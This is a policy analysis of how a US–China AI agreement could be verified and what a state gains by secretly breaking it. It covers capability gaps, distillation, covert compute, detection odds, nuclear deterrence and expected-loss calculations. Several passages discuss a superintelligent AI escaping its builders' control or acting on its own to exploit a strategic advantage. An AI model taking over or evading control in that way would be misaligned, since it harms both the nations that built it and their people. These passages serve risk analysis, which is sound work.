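*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, distinguishes two kinds of lag. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. CAISI's figures measure the backward-looking gap, but a state that has just discovered a violation needs to know the forward-looking one.

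The time by which a follower trails the leader can differ a lot from the time it would need to reach the leader's current level. Models with open weights (which anyone can download) are an example. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three in an earlier study. The average difference was eight points on Epoch's index. At 14 points a year, a follower would take about seven months to gain eight points. The four-month lag is shorter because the frontier had recently advanced faster than its long-term trend.

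GLM-5.2's hacking scores are a more extreme case. CAISI estimated that the model was only four months behind the leaders, but it earned 21% of the available points on ExploitBench, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The leaders had improved so quickly that four months made a very large difference in skill.

### What secrecy would take away

All these followers have been learning from the leaders. They read published research and study released products. They can also use a technique called distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the replies. The developer can then pick up some of the stronger model's skills without working out how its makers produced them.

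On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

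The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. The British and American testers switched off the leading models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions keep those safeguards on. A developer distilling the public versions would get few useful answers about hacking. If this explanation is right, Kimi K3's hacking results hint at how followers perform when they cannot copy the leaders.

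A secret programme would sell no access and publish no papers, so its rival would have nothing to distil. Gan assumes that 81% of a follower's early progress comes from the leader. If so, a follower that lost all of that help would progress at only about a fifth of its previous pace, and even if the share were much lower, the delay would be long.

The published lags also leave out models that companies have built but not released. If the leader keeps each new model to itself for three months, a follower that appears eight months behind is really 11 months behind. A covert project would release nothing, so the honest state might not know the size of the gap even after finding the data centre. Defectors or captured files could reveal the cheater's methods, but a government can't rely on getting either.

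If the United States cheats, today's lag of six to nine months is therefore better treated as the minimum time China would need to catch up, unless the American project has very few chips. The lag is a poor guide to how quickly the United States would catch up if China cheated. Chinese companies follow with much less compute than the leaders have, whereas the United States would probably have far more than a Chinese covert project. American companies have also led throughout the period Epoch measured, so there is no recent evidence of how quickly they would catch up. The compute-based formula is more useful for the American case, with time added for rediscovering the cheater's methods.

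### How the agreement erases the leader's advantage

If an agreement caps capability, the follower can legally reach the cap while the leader waits. Plan A would also remove most of the leader's secrets. Its "total research transparency" would let anyone see the training code and model designs that a company's own researchers see, and run the same kinds of experiments. The model weights would stay secured.

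Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a METR staff member, supports the idea because outside scientists could study the risks freely and quickly notice when a company broke the rules. But it acknowledges that the United States would have to give up "a huge chunk of its geopolitical lead against China", and expects America's compute advantage to shrink too.

This changes what each side risks by being cheated. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, the average lead in Epoch's data, and a cheater gains eight months before the other side finds out.

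| | Agreement preserves the American lead | Agreement removes it |
|---|---|---|
| China cheats | China is 1 month ahead | China is 8 months ahead |
| The United States cheats | The United States is 15 months ahead | The United States is 8 months ahead |

Levelling the two countries transfers seven months of protection from the United States to China. That makes the agreement more attractive to Beijing and less attractive to Washington.

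The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese leaders would accept a deal because they would otherwise lose the race, and could then lose their power or even their lives. It thinks they have too little compute, and too little time to make up for it with their stronger industry. One reader objected that the plan treats China as a single actor. A deal could make ordinary Chinese people much richer and still weaken Xi Jinping and the officials around him, who would decide whether to sign it. The group's argument does apply to those officials personally, but only if they expect superintelligence soon. The group itself says they currently see AI as just an important economic and military technology.

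Friedman thinks the bargain may be impossible because the concessions that would attract China, access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. If the agreement instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Friedman also cites the planners' own estimate that the agreement has a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. At those odds, American negotiators would have to plan seriously for a new race that the United States would start without its lead.

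Davidson of Forethought similarly objects that China would keep its gains in algorithms, and probably in chip technology, even if the deal failed and both sides destroyed each other's data centres. Given China's industrial strength, Davidson finds it plausible that China would end up dominant whether or not the data centres were destroyed, and fears that the result would be a single global dictator. Davidson still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would raise the risk of Chinese dominance, but would like versions that preserve more of the present balance of power.

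A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether the pause would have "burned our entire lead". The group replied that this would be true only if inspectors could catch a covert project while it was diverting its chips but not afterwards. It expects better verification to rule out such projects by 2040.

If the verification works, this resolves the concern that a cheater would use the pause to get ahead, but not the reader's other concern, that China would legally build models as good as America's best and transparency would stop anyone from gaining a new lead. The reader expected that if the deal then collapsed, dozens of labs around the world would be able to create superintelligence, up from one or two American companies before. The planners deliberately accept much of this. They want several companies in several countries to reach similar levels because they think one project with an overwhelming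 lead would also be dangerous.

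## Judging whether a secret lead would be decisive

If the honest state cannot catch up in time, its loss depends on what the cheater can do with its lead. The United States' current lead of six to nine months does not let it dictate terms to China. A secret lead would have to be much larger, or work differently, to be decisive.

### What counts as decisive

Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sytsma 2026, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the RAND Corporation).

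Most leads fall well short of being decisive. A temporary lead shrinks as rivals invest and copy. A serious military edge can win battles, but the weaker side may still be able to do unbearable damage if its survival is at stake. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Russia's nuclear weapons limit what the United States can force it to do.

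Economic dominance comes closer to Bostrom's idea. Sytsma says a leader has a "decisive economic advantage" when its gains fund further gains until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The leader then has the means to dominate, though it may not choose to.

A secret violation would be decisive only if four things were true:

1. The cheater's lead grows large before anyone discovers it.
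2. The cheater quickly turns the lead into usable power, through hacking, new weapons or industrial growth.
3. That power defeats or gets around the other side's nuclear deterrent.
4. The cheater controls the AI it has built.

If the secret lead stays small, is slow to turn into military power, or leaves the honest state's deterrent intact, the honest state suffers a setback but may recover. If the cheater loses control of its AI, both states could be destroyed.

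### How large a lead can grow in secret

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would be decisive only if it brought an extremely rapid or sudden jump in military capability. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up, or see what was coming and interfere. They also doubt that a state could hide such a project, because its power use, supply chains and researchers would give it away. But they are considering a large national project, and one run on hidden chips would leave fewer traces.

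The secret project imagined in Plan A would take between four and a half and 13 years, depending on how fast algorithms improve. At the historical detection rate of about 0.12 a year, it would have a 58% chance of finishing undetected if it took four and a half years, and a 21% chance if it took 13. If better monitoring raised the rate to 0.3, those chances would fall to 26% and 2%. A large secret lead is therefore quite possible if good methods leak and monitoring is weak, and unlikely otherwise.

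The cheater would also have few chips to run its AI on. In the scenario, the rest of the world has 400 times as much compute. If a superintelligent system took as much compute to run as a permitted one, the others could run 400 copies of their AI for each copy of the cheater's. Nobody knows how many expert-level systems it would take to hold off one superintelligent system, but the cheater could not assume it would win.

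### Turning better AI into power

Hacking would probably be the fastest route to a decisive advantage, because it needs no factories. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine a company that could produce the equivalent of a million programmers on demand, each as good as the top 1% of people. Mitre warned that this ability could suddenly become a decisive "wonder weapon". A cheater could use it to cripple the honest state's data centres, which would turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. But the honest state would have its own AI to find and repair weaknesses, and probably far more chips to run it on.

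New weapons would take longer. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. Part of the evidence is that two American rocket companies spend between half and 70% of their money on research, development and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving is possible on these figures, but only if the companies also cut their production costs by 70% to 80%. Pimpale thinks there is room for this, since a satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000 while its parts cost a few thousand.

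Industrial growth could eventually matter most. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses American data on what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Today a new factory needs workers, so there is little point in reinvesting most of what the economy makes. If robots could build more robots, output could double about once a year, even with 2017 technology.

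When both sides grow at the same rate, a head start multiplies output by:

output ratio = 2^(lead / doubling time)

| Doubling time | 8-month lead | 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.2 times the output | 1.6 times |
| 1 year (Binder's estimate) | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| 3 months (invented) | 6 times | 256 times |

The top row is close to the present pace of robot production, which doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. A shortage of precision gears limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, and output cannot rise far above the current trend until new factories open. Binder also expects a slow start, with the economy's total production and electricity supply each taking several years to double.

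In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson considers whether a leader could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone. One argument is that growth would keep speeding up after AI can do all human work. The leader would always be further along the curve, so a constant lead in months would become an ever larger lead in output, as the lower rows of the table show. Davidson sets aside possible intervention by other countries. A commenter on the piece thinks even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, but only if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

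A cheater would struggle to hide an industrial build-out, because factories, power stations and mines are easy to see from space. The honest state would discover the build-out long before it produced an overwhelming arsenal, and could respond with its own build-out, sabotage or threats while the gap was still small.

### What RAND's simulations found

Sytsma's model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Each gap can widen the others. Better AI spreads further through the economy, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income buys more hardware. Imitation and wear tend to narrow the gaps.

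In about half of 4,000 simulations, a leader with a head start of between three months and two years had at least 100 times the follower's income after 20 years. Where investment responded quickly, making the head start eight times longer, from three months to two years, raised that share only from 46% to 62%.

Whether AI sped up its own progress mattered far more, and it did so in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Sytsma did not try to estimate how likely AI is to speed up its own progress. The model drew the strength of the effect evenly from a range in which five-eighths of the values make AI progress self-reinforcing. The "about half" figure therefore depends on the chosen ranges, and would be much lower if self-reinforcing progress is unlikely.

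In a summary also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about ten years when AI accelerates itself, and the fastest cases take about three. If the follower waited until the leader was five times richer before imposing strong restrictions on the leader's chips and supplies, it prevented the 100-fold gap in only 12% of cases with self-improving AI, compared with 93% without it.

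The model measures income, leaves out war and alliances, and assumes that AI stays under control. It provides good support for the claim that a small lead could grow into economic dominance over a decade, but little for the claim that a cheater could win within months of being discovered.

### Whether the nuclear deterrent would hold

A country can deter attack as long as enough of its nuclear weapons would survive to strike back. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could take away this "second strike" in three ways. It could destroy all the weapons at once, cut the communications that leaders need to order a launch, or shoot down whatever the defender launched. AI could help with each, but the defender has countermeasures, many of them cheap.

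| Target | What AI might do for an attacker | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combine sonar, satellite radar and underwater drones to track them | Use decoys and jamming, or stay in protected waters |
| Mobile missiles | Pick out launchers in masses of satellite data | Hide them under netting, build dummies, drive faster |
| Missiles in flight | Make interceptors cheaper and tell warheads from decoys | Launch more decoys, or deliver weapons by sea |
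| Command networks | Break in and delay orders | Keep separate networks, deep bunkers and standing orders |

British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the country. Winter-Levy cited an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

An attacker has almost no room for error. If its rival had 300 nuclear missiles and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, it would have only a 5% chance of destroying them all, and on average three would survive. If it could also shoot down 90% of the survivors, its chance of escaping unharmed would rise to 74%, which still leaves a one-in-four chance of losing at least one city. These odds assume that each missile's survival is independent of the others', but one undetected submarine or one successful kind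 of decoy could save dozens of warheads at once. The attacker also could never rehearse the whole operation against the real targets.

Pimpale thinks an AI leader could overcome these odds by making the necessary equipment cheap. Satellites would look for the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface, lasers would search up to 200 metres down, and underwater drones would follow any submarines found. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would target the missiles that survived. Very accurate, low-yield warheads might reduce the deaths from an attack from millions to tens of thousands, which could make leaders less reluctant to order one. The defender could build more missiles, but without equally good AI, each missile might cost more than the attacker would spend to counter it.

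*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly argues that nuclear weapons only buy time for a state that lacks a comparable AI industry. But experts do not expect deterrence to end soon. According to *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026), they expect Russia to keep its ability to retaliate despite growing American defences, and Russia is developing weapons such as Burevestnik partly to get around future defences.

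The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different periods in mind. The projects Pimpale describes would take until the mid-2030s, and rivals would see the satellites go up. Those projects could decide a long contest between a rich leader and a poor follower, but a covert AI project could not finish them before it was discovered. In the first months after discovery, the deterrent would probably still work.

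Better analysis of existing intelligence is the main exception. A state already has years of satellite images and intercepted signals, and Winter-Levy pointed out that rivals might not notice if its AI suddenly became much better at interpreting them. Very fast progress could therefore open a brief "window of vulnerability" before the other side moved its launchers or changed its routines. Leaders who attacked would still have to trust that the AI had found every weapon, and they could lose cities if it had missed any.

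China has more reason than the United States to fear a rival's secret lead. American submarines can reach the open ocean directly from two coasts, whereas Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow straits during the Cold War, and the US Navy became quite good at tracking them. China relies partly on truck-mounted missiles, which AI might find, and has fewer warheads to lose. A covert American project could therefore threaten China's deterrent sooner than a Chinese one could threaten America's.

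A lead could also make war more likely without making it winnable. *Against racing to AGI* warns that states which fear losing their weapons will move towards hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous warnings more seriously. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) discusses a further step that some strategists would take, automating retaliation. Critics of automation point to VRYAN, a Soviet computer program for assessing the risk of an American first strike, which heightened Soviet fears in the early 1980s.

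A cheater that relied on wealth, hacking or propaganda would find it hard to subdue a rival that could still destroy its cities with nuclear weapons, even if that rival became poor and isolated. Winter-Levy conceded that new forms of pressure might emerge, but noted that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output and still struggle to change its behaviour. That gap is ten times the one Sytsma uses to mark extreme dominance.

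### The Manhattan Trap

"The Manhattan Trap", by Katzke and Futerman, addresses Americans who want to race to superintelligence, but its argument also applies to a cheater. The beliefs that make a secret lead tempting also imply that building superintelligence would be extremely dangerous for the builder.

A cheater wants superintelligence because it expects the system to overpower a nuclear-armed great power. A system that strong could also overpower the state that built it, so losing control of it would be as bad as losing to the rival, and more likely. To become decisive, the AI must improve too fast for anyone else to keep up, which would leave its developers little time to check whether the methods that controlled last month's system still work. Competition also draws people and chips away from safety research.

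Even an obedient system could bring down the government that ordered it. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own army, courts and party as over foreign powers, which would make a coup much easier. A president or general secretary who approved the project would have to trust them completely.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. A cheater's position also differs somewhat from a racer's, because it could go slowly if its rival has really stopped. But each extra year gives inspectors another chance to find the cheater, and chips used for safety tests are unavailable for making progress.

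One analysis concludes that the two states face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to comply. In its example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a state should comply whenever it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will.

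The conclusion depends on the 2, which treats superintelligence as worth little even to a government that gets it alone. A more confident government would value domination more highly. If it set that value at 12 and the value of losing control at zero, it would gain by cheating on a compliant rival as long as it put the risk of losing control below 17%. If it set the value of domination at 20, it would gain by cheating at any risk below 50%.

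RAND researchers have found reasons to expect either racing or cooperation. A RAND newsletter describes a study finding that the race could be a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by racing whatever the other does. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding shared dangers, such as AI with the wrong goals, could create conditions for cooperation. These dangers deter only leaders who believe in them, so publishing convincing evidence of them might prevent more cheating than another layer of inspections.

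An analyst should not estimate the four conditions separately and multiply the averages, because all four depend on the speed of AI progress. Very fast progress would make a secret lead larger and harder to counter, but also harder to control. Suppose that in a fast world the cheater had a 50% chance of a large secret lead, then a 70% chance of turning it into power in time and a 50% chance of defeating the deterrent. It would meet all three conditions in 17.5% of cases. If it then had even odds of keeping control of its AI, the honest state would face a 9% chance of subordination and a 9% chance of a disaster that engulfed the cheater too. In a slow world with chances of 20%, 20% and 10%, the cheater would meet the first three conditions in only 0.4% of cases. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the speed of AI progress matters so much to the result.

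### The American atomic monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but this monopoly did not settle its contest with the Soviet Union. The period is the closest thing to a test of whether a temporary technological monopoly can settle a contest between great powers.

The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

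The bomb brought few political gains either. It probably reassured America's allies and made Moscow more cautious, but Stalin still blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The United States had proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed when Stalin realised that the West could easily outvote the Soviet Union.

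Some Americans wanted to use the nuclear monopoly while it lasted, and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders thought the public would not accept such an attack, and that they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts that American and British aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion on paper filters, but some senior officials at first refused to believe the evidence.

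The comparison with AI is reassuring in one way. For four years only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it still could not coerce the Soviet Union. The United States and China both have them now, so to be decisive, an AI lead would have to achieve much more than the bomb did.

In other ways the precedent of the American bomb is less reassuring. A lead in AI might help its holder extend that lead, as the bomb could not, and let its holder disrupt a rival's laboratories from a distance. American restraint is also weak evidence of how a cheater would behave. The United States built its bomb during a world war and broke no treaty to get it, whereas a government that had secretly violated an agreement would already have shown it would take large risks for an advantage. According to Dialogue Review, Bostrom adds that many of the reasons people hold back from exploiting such an advantage,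 including their dislike of staking everything on one bet, may not apply to an AI acting on its own.

### What would a state do with a year of supremacy?

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern asks supporters of an AI arms race what the winner would do with its lead. In Gwern's scenario, the United States gets human-level AI a year or two before China. Xi Jinping then declares an emergency, and China starts to catch up, helped by knowing that human-level AI is possible. The United States could hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale, bomb them, sell China a licence, or do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth. Gwern doubts that a government would carry out the drastic options, and thinks the mild ones would leave the winner with little benefit from the race. Asking the AI for a plan would not help if the government would refuse to carry out any plan that would work.

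A cheater would face the same choice with less time. It could not make threats with a secret lead, but revealing the lead would prompt the other side to restart its own programme and perhaps attack. A cheater with no plan for when it reveals its lead has probably gained only a better position in the next negotiation.

Some doubt that even superintelligence would bring near-unlimited power. Winter-Levy pointed to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States lost despite overwhelming technological superiority. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom Winter-Levy cited, argues that some problems in finding hidden weapons may be too hard for any computer. The Modern War Institute cites Jeffrey Ding's research on electricity and other broad technologies, which took decades to transform economies. A country's ability to use these technologies often mattered more than having invented them.

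These are good reasons to expect delays. Vietnam and Afghanistan are less convincing examples, because a cheater would only have to stop its rival from rebuilding its AI, which is a much smaller task than governing a hostile population and winning its loyalty. But it would still have to do this to a country with nuclear weapons.

### A scale of outcomes

These distinctions give a government a rough scale for the damage a secret lead could do.

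| Outcome | What the cheater can do | Evidence that would place a case here |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of months | Build better models and bargain from a stronger position | Higher test scores, but a steady pace of research |
| Serious military or intelligence edge | Win more crises and read more secrets, though the deterrent holds | Repeated break-ins to well-defended networks, or new weapons in tests |
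| Growing economic dominance | Outbuild its rival by more each year | AI that speeds up its own development, and factories and power plants that multiply |
| Window of nuclear vulnerability | Make threats that its rival may not dare to resist | Signs that it can track most submarines and launchers or disrupt command networks |
| Permanent subordination | Stop its rival from retaliating, rearming or rebuilding its AI | No reliable second strike, no way to catch up, and an AI that still obeys the cheater |

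Loss of control does not belong on the scale, because it could happen before the cheater gained any of these powers and would threaten both countries.

The present gap between American and Chinese companies belongs in the top row, perhaps with some elements of the second row in hacking. A covert project that inspectors find halfway through would usually stay in the top two rows. The lower rows become realistic if AI is improving itself quickly, and above all if the cheater openly breaks out of the agreement after years of data-centre construction, because it would then have the chips to run its new systems in huge numbers.

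It would be hard to judge at the time which row applies. The Modern War Institute doubts that intelligence agencies will have any way of detecting a rival's superintelligence comparable to the paper filters that picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises that simulated the arrival of human-level AI. Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, and those who believed the first country to get human-level AI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

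A government might start a war if it mistook a lead of months for a decisive one. If it waited for factories to appear before acting, it might miss the years when pressure could still work. Test scores alone cannot show whether a lead is decisive, because the same score could come from steady progress or from the start of an intelligence explosion. It would be more useful to know how much of the cheater's research AI was doing, and whether each new model was arriving faster than the last.

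The honest state can also act before any violation to make a bad outcome less likely. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's sudden AI advantage instead of relying on gaining one first. They recommend a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. Extra decoys, separate command networks and well-protected data centres would be useful against a cheater, and a government could start on them without the other side's agreement.

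## Combining the estimates to judge a proposed agreement

A government can combine these estimates in four steps. It chooses the capability it fears, because every later number depends on that choice. It estimates the violator's breakout time as a range, with a probability for each value. It subtracts the detection and response lags to see how often the warning margin would be positive. Then it puts a cost on each outcome and weights the costs by their probabilities:

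expected loss from a violation = (chance of discovery in time × smaller loss) + (chance of late discovery × larger loss)

The cases below measure losses on a common scale, where zero is the honest state's position if both sides comply and 100 is permanent subordination. A rival's lead of a few months counts as a loss of 5. Some risk remains even at zero. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising their interview with Kokotajlo, report that he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A.

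All the inputs are illustrative, and a government would replace them with its own.

### A small covert project under an early deal

Suppose China hides 500,000 H100e, and the United States fears AI that outperforms the best human scientists. The deal freezes AI at the level of the Automated Coder, from which a leading lab would need another 18 months to reach that capability. The covert project has about one-thirtieth of such a lab's compute and works 11 times more slowly, so it would need more than 16 years without better algorithms.

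Better algorithms would shorten the project to 3.4 years if they improved threefold a year, 5.2 years at half that pace, and eight years if they improved only tenfold per decade. Washington gives the middle figure a 50% probability and the other two 25% each.

The detection rate is 0.2 a year, between the historical rate of about 0.12 and the 0.3 that better monitoring might achieve. Countermeasures take a year to work, so Washington has to discover the project at least a year before it finishes:

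chance of late discovery = e^(−detection rate × (breakout time − response lag))

With a breakout time of 5.2 years, Washington has 4.2 years to find the project and a 43% chance of failing to find it in that time. The chance of failure is 62% for the fast project and 25% for the slow one, and the weighted average of the two is also 43%.

If Washington acts in time, it loses 5 points. If it acts late, it loses only 50, because the project may finish without gaining a decisive lead. The expected loss is 0.57 × 5 + 0.43 × 50, or about 24 points.

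### The same project when AI research is nearly automated

Now suppose the two governments sign a little more than a year later, when a leading lab would need only three more months. The chips, the detection rate and the response lag stay the same. The covert project's breakout time falls to between 1.5 and 2.3 years, which leaves Washington about 6 to 16 months to discover it.

The chance of late discovery rises to 84%, and the expected loss to 43 points. Better enforcement could not make up for the delay in signing. Even if Washington doubled the detection rate and cut the response lag from a year to three months, the chance of late discovery would be 52%, still higher than under the early deal with ordinary enforcement.

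### An American breakout, seen from Beijing

In the third case, the United States openly breaks the agreement in 2033, when it has 100 times as much compute as before the deal. Beijing fears superintelligence, and American labs were a year away from building it when the deal began.

In *Plan A*, a post about the research its plan still needs, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times less compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The central estimate is slightly higher than the fivefold effect Davidson uses. Applied to an increase in compute, it implies that 100 times more would shorten a year-long explosion to about ten days, with a range of six to 30. The 30-day figure deserves weight because more chips cannot shorten every experiment, as a commenter on Forethought's critique points out. Beijing assigns a 50% probability to ten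 days and 25% each to six and 30 days.

Monitors raise the alarm on the first day. Beijing estimates a 30% chance that its countermeasures would take effect by day four, a 40% chance that hesitation by leaders would delay them until day nine, and a 30% chance that a dispute over the evidence would delay them until day 20. Comparing each of these delays with each breakout time gives a 68% chance that China could stop the explosion.

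Chinese leaders might still decide not to destroy the American data centres. If there is a 50% chance that they would, the chance of stopping the explosion falls to 34%.

The smaller loss is also large in this case. The United States would destroy China's data centres in return, and China would again have about a tenth of America's compute. Suppose Beijing would lose 30 points from that, but 80 from a completed American breakout, because the United States would have so many chips to run its new systems on. The expected loss is then 63 points.

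| | Early covert project | Late covert project | Open breakout in 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that cheats | China | China | United States |
| Breakout time | 3.4 to 8 years | 1.5 to 2.3 years | 6 to 30 days |
| Chance of a late response or none | 43% | 84% | 66% |
| Smaller and larger loss | 5 and 50 | 5 and 50 | 30 and 80 |
| Expected loss | 24 | 43 | 63 |

A reversible kill switch would help China more than faster monitors would. If China lost only 5 points by stopping the American chips for a few days, and its leaders were 90% likely to do it, the expected loss would fall from 63 to 34. This assumes the United States had not disabled the switches.

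By 2040, with 10,000 times the original compute, the same rule gives a breakout time of about seven hours, with a range of two hours to a little over two days. Even Beijing's fastest response would come too late. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses chips with built-in compliance checks, argues that near-real-time verification makes an agreement more stable because a violator would have to complete a decisive action very quickly, perhaps in hours. The argument is strong while compute is scarce. Under Plan A's growth, however, a violator might eventually be able to build superintelligence in hours, though it would need longer to use it.

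### Which inputs matter most

The table shows how changing one input at a time affects the first case's expected loss of 24 points.

| Input | Better value | Worse value | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if discovery comes too late | 20 | 100 | 11 to 46 |
| Detection rate per year | 0.4 | 0.1 | 14 to 34 |
| Lab work left when the deal begins | 18 months (unchanged) | 3 months | 24 to 43 |
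| Hidden chips | A third as many | Three times as many | 19 to 32 |
| Response lag | 3 months | 3 years | 22 to 34 |

The result depends most on how bad it would be to discover the violation too late, and that estimate has the least evidence behind it. Two officials who share the same views on chips and inspections could still reach opposite conclusions about an agreement if only one of them thinks superintelligence would be decisive.

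A government can do more about the other inputs, especially the date of signing and the detection rate. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. That is cheap, but governments would also have to spend on intelligence and whistleblowers to find hidden chips sooner.

Using the average breakout time can badly understate the risk of late discovery. Suppose Washington adds to the first case a 10% chance that the covert project finds a much better method and finishes in one year, and a 10% chance that it struggles and needs 40. The average breakout time rises from 5.5 years to 8.5. Putting 8.5 years into the formula gives a 22% chance of late discovery, but working out each possibility separately gives 45%. The possibility of a 40-year project raises the average without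 reducing the risk from a one-year project.

The losses have a long tail too. A 1% chance of losing 100 points has the same expected value as a certain loss of one point, but a state could recover only from the smaller loss. A government should therefore consider the chance of the worst outcome as well as the expected loss. It should also account for correlations between the inputs. If late discovery means a loss of 80 points when the project is fast, 50 in the middle case and 20 when it is slow, the expected loss in the first case rises from 24 to 27.

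These figures are the losses if a violation happens. To decide whether to sign, a government multiplies them by the probability that its rival will cheat, and compares the result with the loss it expects from having no agreement. If Washington expects an open race to leave it 15 points worse off than mutual compliance, it should accept the early deal as long as it puts the chance of cheating below about 60%. Under the late deal, the limit is 35%. Because Beijing is behind, it might expect to lose 30 points in a race. It could then accept up to a 48% chance of an American breakout in 2033, even though its expected loss from a breakout is much larger.

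### Setting the ceiling by breakout time

Most proposals set a limit first and then estimate how long a violator would need to pass it. A proposal written shortly before the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, modeled on the Iran deal, instead starts with a desired breakout time and sets the ceiling low enough to provide it.

The proposal would limit permitted AI to a level from which a skilled team with ample resources would need at least two to three years to build a gravely dangerous system. It counts fully autonomous self-improvement and the ability to carry out biological attacks as dangerous capabilities. It rejects the simpler option of freezing AI just below the danger line, because a model at that level could be harmless in itself and still leave inspectors too little time. AI speeds up its own development, so a developer would get from 80% of the way to 100% faster than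 from 60% to 80%.

According to the proposal, governments need at least a year to react, partly because many organisations hold their top-level meetings only once a year. The rest of the margin allows for error. If governments are wrong by a factor of three, they still have a year if they aimed for three years, but only four months if they aimed for one. The proposal describes the exact figure as arbitrary.

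Its author thought in September that fully self-improving AI was only one or two years away, so freezing AI at its current level would not have met the target. The author leaned toward destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Governments could also gain time by removing chips. The proposal suggests that allowing GPT-6 with a given number of chips might provide about the same breakout time as allowing an older model, Fable 5.0, with twice as many. But governments could not move the starting point back further than the best models anyone can already download, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind the leading ones.

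The authorities could also lower the ceiling later. Suppose the best permitted model, Model 8, is 20% more capable than Model 7, and someone leaks a method that makes training 20% more efficient. The authorities would consider deleting Model 8 and making Model 7 the new ceiling. If someone released the weights of a model above the ceiling, nobody could recall them, so the authorities would instead cut the number of chips that anyone may hold.

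Whether two to three years is enough depends on who the violator is. If a covert project on hidden chips needed three years, the honest state would have a 67% chance of discovering it too late, given the detection rate and response lag from the first case. To have an 80% chance of acting in time, the honest state would need a detection rate of about 0.8 a year, nearly seven times the historical rate.

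The proposal seems to be based on a stronger violator, since it assumes a team with ample resources. If a leading lab would need two to three years, a covert project with 30 times less compute would need about four years if algorithms improved threefold a year, and nine to 11 years if they improved tenfold a decade. That is a much better margin, provided that few methods leak. A treaty that sets a breakout time should therefore specify how many chips and what algorithms the assumed violator has.

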